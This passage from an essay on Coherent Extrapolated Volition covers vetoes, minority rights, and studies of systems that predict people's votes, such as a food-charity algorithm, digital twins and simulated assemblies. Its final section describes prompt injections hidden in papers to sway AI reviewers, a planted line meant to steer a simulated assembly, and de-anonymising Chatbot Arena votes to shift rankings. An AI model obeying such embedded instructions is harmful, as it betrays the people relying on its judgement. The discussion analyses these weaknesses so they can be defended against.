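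If a second person also demands half, nothing is left for the other 98, and the plan will probably fail even though all 100 could have gained from it. If each person independently has a 1% chance of making such a demand, the chance that at least two will is about 26%. Among eight billion people, at least two almost certainly would.

An AI that read the woman's mind would know if she was bluffing, and could advise the others to refuse. But she could spend the previous year training herself to find an equal share so humiliating that she would really rather have nothing. The designers could instead require only 90 approvals. She would then need ten allies to block the plan, but any 90 people could also approve a plan that ruined the other ten over their objections.

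Giving everyone a veto would cause problems even if nobody were greedy. Cederborg points out that in a large enough group, anything a powerful AI might do will make someone worse off, and so will doing nothing. An AI that had to avoid making anyone worse off would therefore have no permissible option.

His own rule gives people less to bargain with. Steve can't block a cure for malaria, because other people's wish to be cured isn't about him. But suppose 99 neighbours want him to move so they can build a dam where his house stands, and his moving is worth 10 to each of them. He could demand almost 990 for his approval. Part of this might be fair compensation for losing his home. But he would also have a reason to persuade the AI that as many plans as possible were about him, for example by buying land wherever his neighbours might want to build.

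### Minority rights

Christian Rovner, a questioner in the 2004 essay, worries that a majority of extrapolated people could coerce everyone else. Yudkowsky had admitted that a selfish majority might vote to disenfranchise the rest. He tells Rovner that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, so if most people, on reflection, don't believe in a right, that right might lose. He then asks whether Rovner would want a small minority to have power over him through its idea of an inalienable right. Rovner answers that he wants minorities to have power only over themselves.

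Yudkowsky replies that this would build individual control into the procedure from the start. When Rovner says that libertarians don't impose their will on others, Yudkowsky tells him to go one step further by not imposing libertarianism on humankind. His reason is still that a collective can switch to individual rights, while separate individuals can't switch back. He says he would begin with individuals if the switch were possible only in the other direction. He admits that he is wrong to allow coercion if libertarianism is correct, but he isn't sure that it is.

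Yudkowsky guesses that the next procedure will include a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds humanity forever. He won't write it himself because he expects he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. In the meantime, he can offer Rovner a Last Judge as protection.

The argument about switching is weaker than it looks, because a majority can create individual rights but the people who most need those rights can't create them alone. If the first vote disenfranchises a minority, its members have no way to regain their votes. Designers could reduce this danger with a temporary rule that nobody loses their vote in the second round. Yudkowsky might object that even this rule imposes the programmers' morals. But the programmers have already decided that everyone counts in the first round, and extending that decision by one round would impose little more.

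### Voting directly

Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to become less necessary over time. He thinks direct voting is a bad idea at first because people's decisions often conflict with their volitions. Once Fred knows where the diamond is, he asks for box B himself and the AI has nothing to correct. As people grow wiser, the same should happen with harder questions, until their votes decide the outcome. The AI would overrule people less and less, so the designers don't have to choose a date for switching to direct voting.

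Direct voting would give everyone a voice as well as a vote, because they could know what they were voting on and change anything, including the rules. But they could also lie on their ballots, which would bring back the strategic voting that having the AI read their minds was supposed to prevent.

The more serious difficulty is that the AI judges whether people are ready for control. It compares Fred's vote with its own prediction of what he would want on reflection. If that prediction is wrong, a wise vote looks foolish, and the more firmly Fred sticks to it, the less ready he seems. The people the AI understood worst would wait longest for control, even though its predictions about them would need the most correction.

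To avoid this, designers could increase the weight of people's actual votes by one percentage point a year, regardless of the AI's assessment of them. After a century, extrapolation would have no influence. People might still be foolish by then, but democracies already take that risk by letting citizens vote at 18 without testing their judgement.

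## Systems that already predict how people would vote

Several working systems predict what people would choose and combine the predictions into a decision. They extrapolate much less than CEV would, usually predicting a person's answers to some questions from their answers to others. But they show how well software can represent individuals and how people react to being represented this way.

### One delivery at a food charity

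412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects food that shops would otherwise waste. When a shop calls, a staff member chooses a food pantry, shelter or similar organisation for the food, and a volunteer drives it there. On busy days, each staff member had to place more than 100 donations. Staff often chose organisations they had used recently, so 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software to recommend recipients, but first somebody had to decide how much further volunteers should drive to reach people in greater need.

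In *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), the charity's donors, volunteers and staff, along with employees of the recipient organisations, built 23 models of how they thought the charity should share out the food. The models then voted on each delivery.

Each participant first saw 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary recipients and chose one from each pair. For example, one might be a short drive away in a fairly rich area, and the other half an hour away in a poor one. The software then built a model of how much weight the person seemed to give to travel time, poverty, recent donations and other factors. Participants could also write their own scoring rule as a second model. Finally, they saw graphs of both models and every test case in which a model disagreed with their own answer, and picked the model that represented them better. Of the 15 people who got this far, ten picked the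 software's model and five picked their own rule.

Suppose a shop offers bread and there are three possible recipients. Near is five minutes away, in an area where 10% of people are poor. Middle is ten minutes away, and 35% are poor. Far is 30 minutes away, and 50% are poor. One volunteer's model adds a point for each percentage point of poverty and subtracts a point for each minute of driving. Near scores 5, Middle 25 and Far 20, so the model ranks them Middle, Far, Near. Everyone else's model also ranks the three. The system combines the rankings with the Borda count, which here gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third.

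The participants thought some groups should have more votes than others, and even the donors thought donors should have the fewest. On average, they gave staff 46 votes out of 100, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Three members of staff shared the 46 votes and six donors shared the 11, so each member of staff counted for more than eight times as much as each donor.

If all the volunteers agree with the model above, the staff rank the recipients Near, Middle, Far, and everyone else ranks them Far, Middle, Near, then Middle gets 119 points, Near 92 and Far 89. Middle wins, though only the volunteers rank it first. In the real system, a staff member sees the top 12 organisations, along with how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

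Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It spread the food more evenly than the staff had and sent more of it to poor areas. The median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

### What the participants thought of their models

To test the models, 14 participants answered 50 new questions each. The learned models predicted 83% of their answers on average, and the participants' own rules predicted 78%. A coin toss would get 50%. The learned models were right 92% of the time for the two staff members tested, but 77% of the time for the five volunteers. For one volunteer, the learned model was right only 56% of the time, though her own rule got 80%. With so few people, the difference between groups could easily be due to chance, but if it were real, the people with the most votes would also have the most accurate models.

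The director of a shelter and food pantry preferred his own rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, to the learned model, which predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. In Yudkowsky's terms, the learned model was better at predicting his decisions, but the rule may have been closer to his volition. A staff member, whose rule favoured poor areas but whose answers favoured short drives, chose the learned model. She found her rule appealing as an ideal, but decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. An AI could not have inferred from their answers alone which of the two would stand by those answers.

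All the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and made them trust it more. Participants also liked having a person make the final choice. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food. She had worked hard on her own model and couldn't tell whether other people had put as much thought into theirs. She still considered the algorithm fair, since everyone had helped build it.

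The people who would eat the food took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these recipients, who also knew little about how deliveries worked, so employees of the pantries and shelters spoke for them. Those employees had their own interest in the result, because more food for one organisation could mean less for another.

Lee and colleagues argue that gaming the system would be virtually impossible, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions, and only indirectly, though they say this still needs to be tested. I don't think unpredictability gives much protection. One pantry was in an area with a 53% poverty rate, compared with an average of 23%. Its employee didn't need to foresee any particular delivery to know that the pantry would do better if models gave more weight to poverty. The small size of each vote is better protection. With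 380 organisations to rank, an employee who moved their own from the middle of their ranking to the top would raise its score by only about 1.5% of the maximum. But the charity places thousands of donations a year, so a small advantage could add up.

### When the predictions are wrong

Some of the same researchers call this approach "virtual democracy". In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), Kahng, Lee and colleagues show that when software mispredicts some votes, the Borda count usually still gives the right result if one option is clearly ahead on points, but a large family of rules based on majorities can fail badly.

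Suppose 100 people rank ten pantries. Fifty-five of them put pantry A first and pantry B second, and the other 45 put B first and A last, so a majority prefers A to B. Now suppose the software gets one in five close comparisons wrong but is always right when comparing a first choice with a last choice. It will wrongly predict that 11 of A's supporters prefer B. It won't make the opposite mistake about any of B's supporters, because they rank A last. The predicted vote is therefore 56 to 44 for B. With more voters, this wrong result would become more certain.

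Under the Borda count, B beats A by 845 points to 495 if the predictions are perfect, and by 856 to 484 with the errors. The errors don't change the winner, but this is partly because B wins even with perfect predictions, although a majority wanted A. Designers who choose the Borda count for its resistance to errors are also choosing compromise over majority rule. It is also easy to manipulate, so the rule least affected by random errors may still be badly affected by deliberately false rankings.

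Developers of language models often use a majority rule without describing it that way. Halpern and colleagues point out that when people disagree about which of two answers is better, many developers keep only the majority's choice for training and discard the minority's judgements as noise. In their idealised analysis, this ranks answers by how many other answers each one beats. That rule, known as Copeland's, belongs to the family that Kahng and colleagues found to be fragile.

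The guarantee for the Borda count also assumes that the software's mistakes about one person are independent of its mistakes about others. If they are, the chance of a wrong result shrinks very quickly as the number of voters grows. But if the software gave travel time too little weight in every volunteer's model, adding volunteers would just repeat the mistake. In CEV, a single AI would extrapolate everybody, so any misunderstanding of human minds would probably affect millions of extrapolated votes in the same way.

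### Copies made with language models

The models at the food charity handled fewer than ten factors, whereas language models can make predictions about almost any question. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported that they had interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for about two hours each, given the transcripts to a language model, and asked it to answer surveys as each person would.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers had participants repeat the surveys two weeks later and divided the model's accuracy by each person's consistency. If a woman gives the same answer to 80% of the questions and the model matches her on 68%, the score is 0.85. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the model averaged 0.83 on a long-running social survey when it had only the interviews, and 0.86 when it also had some survey answers. A model given only facts such as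 age and sex scored 0.74. In economic games, where people decide how to share or risk money, the score was 0.66.

A later study of "digital twins", as researchers call such copies, was less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins' responses with the people's own in 19 new experiments. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect. Random answers scored 0.629, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. A model given 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, so the hundreds of other answers raised accuracy by only 0.002.

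This can happen because most people give ordinary answers. If nearly everyone rates a policy 4, 5 or 6 out of 7, software that always guesses 5 will rarely be far off, but its guesses won't show who likes the policy more than average. To measure that, Peng and colleagues compared differences between people with differences between their twins. The average correlation was 0.20, so the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. Demographic facts alone gave a correlation of 0.145, so detailed information about individuals helped only a little. If CEV had the same weakness, the AI could report high accuracy while giving everybody nearly the same extrapolated vote.

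The twins did not describe the whole group very well either. Their average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from averaging the answers of ten people chosen at random. Accuracy also varied with people's education, income and politics.

Predictions can still be useful when they supplement people's real answers instead of replacing them. In 2024 Jairo Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo trained language models on Brazilians' choices between policies from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted people's other choices better than assuming that they agreed with their preferred candidate on everything. Adding these predictions to answers from a random sample gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone.

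The newest studies have found similar problems. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether language models could predict people's answers to personality questionnaires from their writing. The models' predictions often stayed close to the average person's answers, even when their average error was low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, came closest to capturing individuals, but only for some traits. Current models are much more capable, so they may do better.

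Predicting how people would react to something new is harder. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) notes that an earlier set of twins was nearly 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, yet reproduced only about half of the experimental effects tested. An experimental effect is a change in people's answers when researchers alter, for instance, the wording or the situation. CEV depends on predicting such changes, since it is based on what people would want if they learned more.

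Participants in most of these studies could not inspect or correct their twins, but people at the food charity could see that their model favoured larger organisations and object that size shouldn't matter. A language model that predicts from 500 answers usually can't reliably report which ones it used. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tries to fix this by identifying in advance which of a person's answers should affect a prediction, and in which direction. A man could then point out, for example, that he saves money because he once lost his job, not because he dislikes risk. But anyone who can see how each answer affects a prediction also has a better idea of which answers to fake.

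### Agreement with statements people haven't seen

Other systems write new proposals and predict who would support them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Find Agreement Among Humans with Diverse Preferences* (Bakker and colleagues, 2022), a language model read group members' opinions and wrote a statement meant to win their agreement. People preferred its statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time.

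The researchers also secretly left out some members' opinions, and those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement. This direct test of influence shows that the model was using individual opinions rather than just writing something bland that anyone would accept.

Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues use predictions to represent larger groups in an approach they call "generative social choice". They surveyed 100 Americans about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users, then had a language model condense their views into five statements. The model first looks for a statement that it predicts 20 participants would rate highly, based on their survey answers. The system assigns the statement to those 20, sets them aside, and repeats the process with the other 80. Afterwards, 93 of the 100 participants said the statements represented them mostly or perfectly.

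The method mathematically guarantees that if 20 people would all rate some possible statement at least 6 out of 7, for example, at least one of them will end up with a statement they rate at least that highly. This prevents the majority from taking all five places and ignoring a large minority. But the guarantee holds only if the model can find the best statements and predict people's ratings correctly. It also doesn't cover a group of 19, and if the list had five statements for eight billion people, it wouldn't cover any group smaller than 1.6 billion.

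The method also gives people a reason to hide opinions they share with most others. A woman who agrees with most people that chatbots should protect privacy, but also wants them to speak her minority language, could mention only the language. Other people would still get the statement about privacy included, and the system could place her in a group that wanted the language. The same trick worked for the woman who loved parks and libraries.

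### Simulating a deliberation

The proposal closest to CEV is *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023) by Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI. Leike suggests using language models to imitate a citizens' assembly, and describes this as a step towards CEV. A real assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody could hold one for each of the millions of value judgements an AI has to make.

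Developers would first collect difficult questions, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion. They would pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss these questions with help from AI assistants. Each participant would also write a page or two about the experiences and beliefs that shaped their views. The developers would then train a language model to imitate the discussions, taking account of each speaker's background. Several copies of the model would debate each new question, playing people with different backgrounds. They would then combine their conclusions by negotiating a compromise or voting.

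Leike imagines a button beside each chatbot answer that users could press to object to the answer. Pressing it would start a simulated assembly, and the user could read the discussion or join in. If the assembly disagreed with the chatbot, the case could go to human reviewers and might change how the developer trains the model.

Users could also write descriptions of themselves and rerun the discussion to see whether their participation would have changed the result. This would give them an unusually clear view of their influence. But someone could describe themselves in 20 different ways and keep the version that moved the result furthest. That would be harmless in a private simulation, but it would let people game the system if the results fed back into training.

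Leike acknowledges several weaknesses in the proposal. Most people would not take part, and the few whose discussions the model learned from would have a large effect on everyone else. The model might rely on stereotypes. If it made a bad decision, people could read the discussion, but there would be no human decision-maker to hold responsible. He also thinks accuracy is hard to measure, and that the best test would be to compare the simulated assembly's decisions with those of real ones. That would be expensive, but designers could do it repeatedly, which they couldn't do with the first round of CEV.

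Unlike CEV, the proposal aims to represent people's present values. Leike thinks it would be technically difficult to simulate people changing their minds. He would wait for real people to do so, then record new discussions and retrain the model. This is slower than extrapolation, but it lets living people decide which changes to accept. He also notes that it is hard to make simulated people better informed without changing their values, because education tends to change people's values. CEV counts some of those changes as progress, so its designers would also have to decide which ones to keep.

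The usual score for digital twins is a poor guide to this, because researchers divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency, which treats any change in her answers as noise. But she may answer differently two weeks later because she has thought about the question. For CEV, a twin that predicted her second answer from her first would be more impressive than one that repeated the first. Researchers could run a small test of this with data from the food charity, where thirteen participants answered more questions after writing their own rules. They could check whether a model that saw only the first answers would predict the later ones. That test would cover only a few hours of reflection on one topic, whereas Yudkowsky has in mind up to fifty years of growing up.

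### Manipulation when something is at stake

Most people in these studies had little reason to cheat. The answers that researchers used to build digital twins didn't decide anything, and Lee and colleagues had tested their algorithm only on past deliveries. People behave differently when a result matters to them, as the experiment with phone users in Kenya showed.

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, is a closer comparison. Visitors see two anonymous answers and pick the better one, and the site combines their choices into a ranking that companies advertise. The anonymity is meant to prevent people from voting for a favourite. In 2025 Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that an attacker could identify which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. In an offline copy of the site with no extra defences, about 1,000 votes were enough to change the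 ranking. Like the ignorance Yudkowsky hopes for, the anonymity hid how a choice would affect the result, but a determined attacker could get around it.

Fake participants can be an even bigger problem. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public to comment on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them to support the repeal, and a 19-year-old student had used software to submit 7.7 million against it. A language model that summarised these comments accurately would have badly distorted public opinion. CEV would face the same problem if it relied on old messages and online posts, because the AI would have to work out which accounts had belonged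 to real people.

Someone can also attack the software itself. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give a positive verdict. Some of the instructions were in white text or tiny type so that human readers wouldn't notice them. A participant in Leike's simulated assembly could add a line to their life story telling the model to make everyone else agree with them. They could describe their own views honestly and still make their vote count for more than its share.

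Designers can screen for known tricks, but showing that none remain is much harder. An and Du describe attempts to prove that a trained auction system gives bidders no reason to lie. So far, these proofs work only in restricted settings, even though an auction bid is just a set of numbers. A similar proof would probably be harder when people describe their lives to a language model, because they can write anything they like.

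Researchers could learn more by giving participants something to gain. At the food charity, for example, they could pay some pantry employees a bonus whenever the algorithm chose their organisation in a simulation. They could compare those employees' models with models built when no money was at stake, and see how much the deliveries changed. They could also let some employees plan together and let others see how the votes were combined. These experiments would still test present opinions rather than volition, but they would measure how far a few motivated people could move a result that others had tried to reach honestly.
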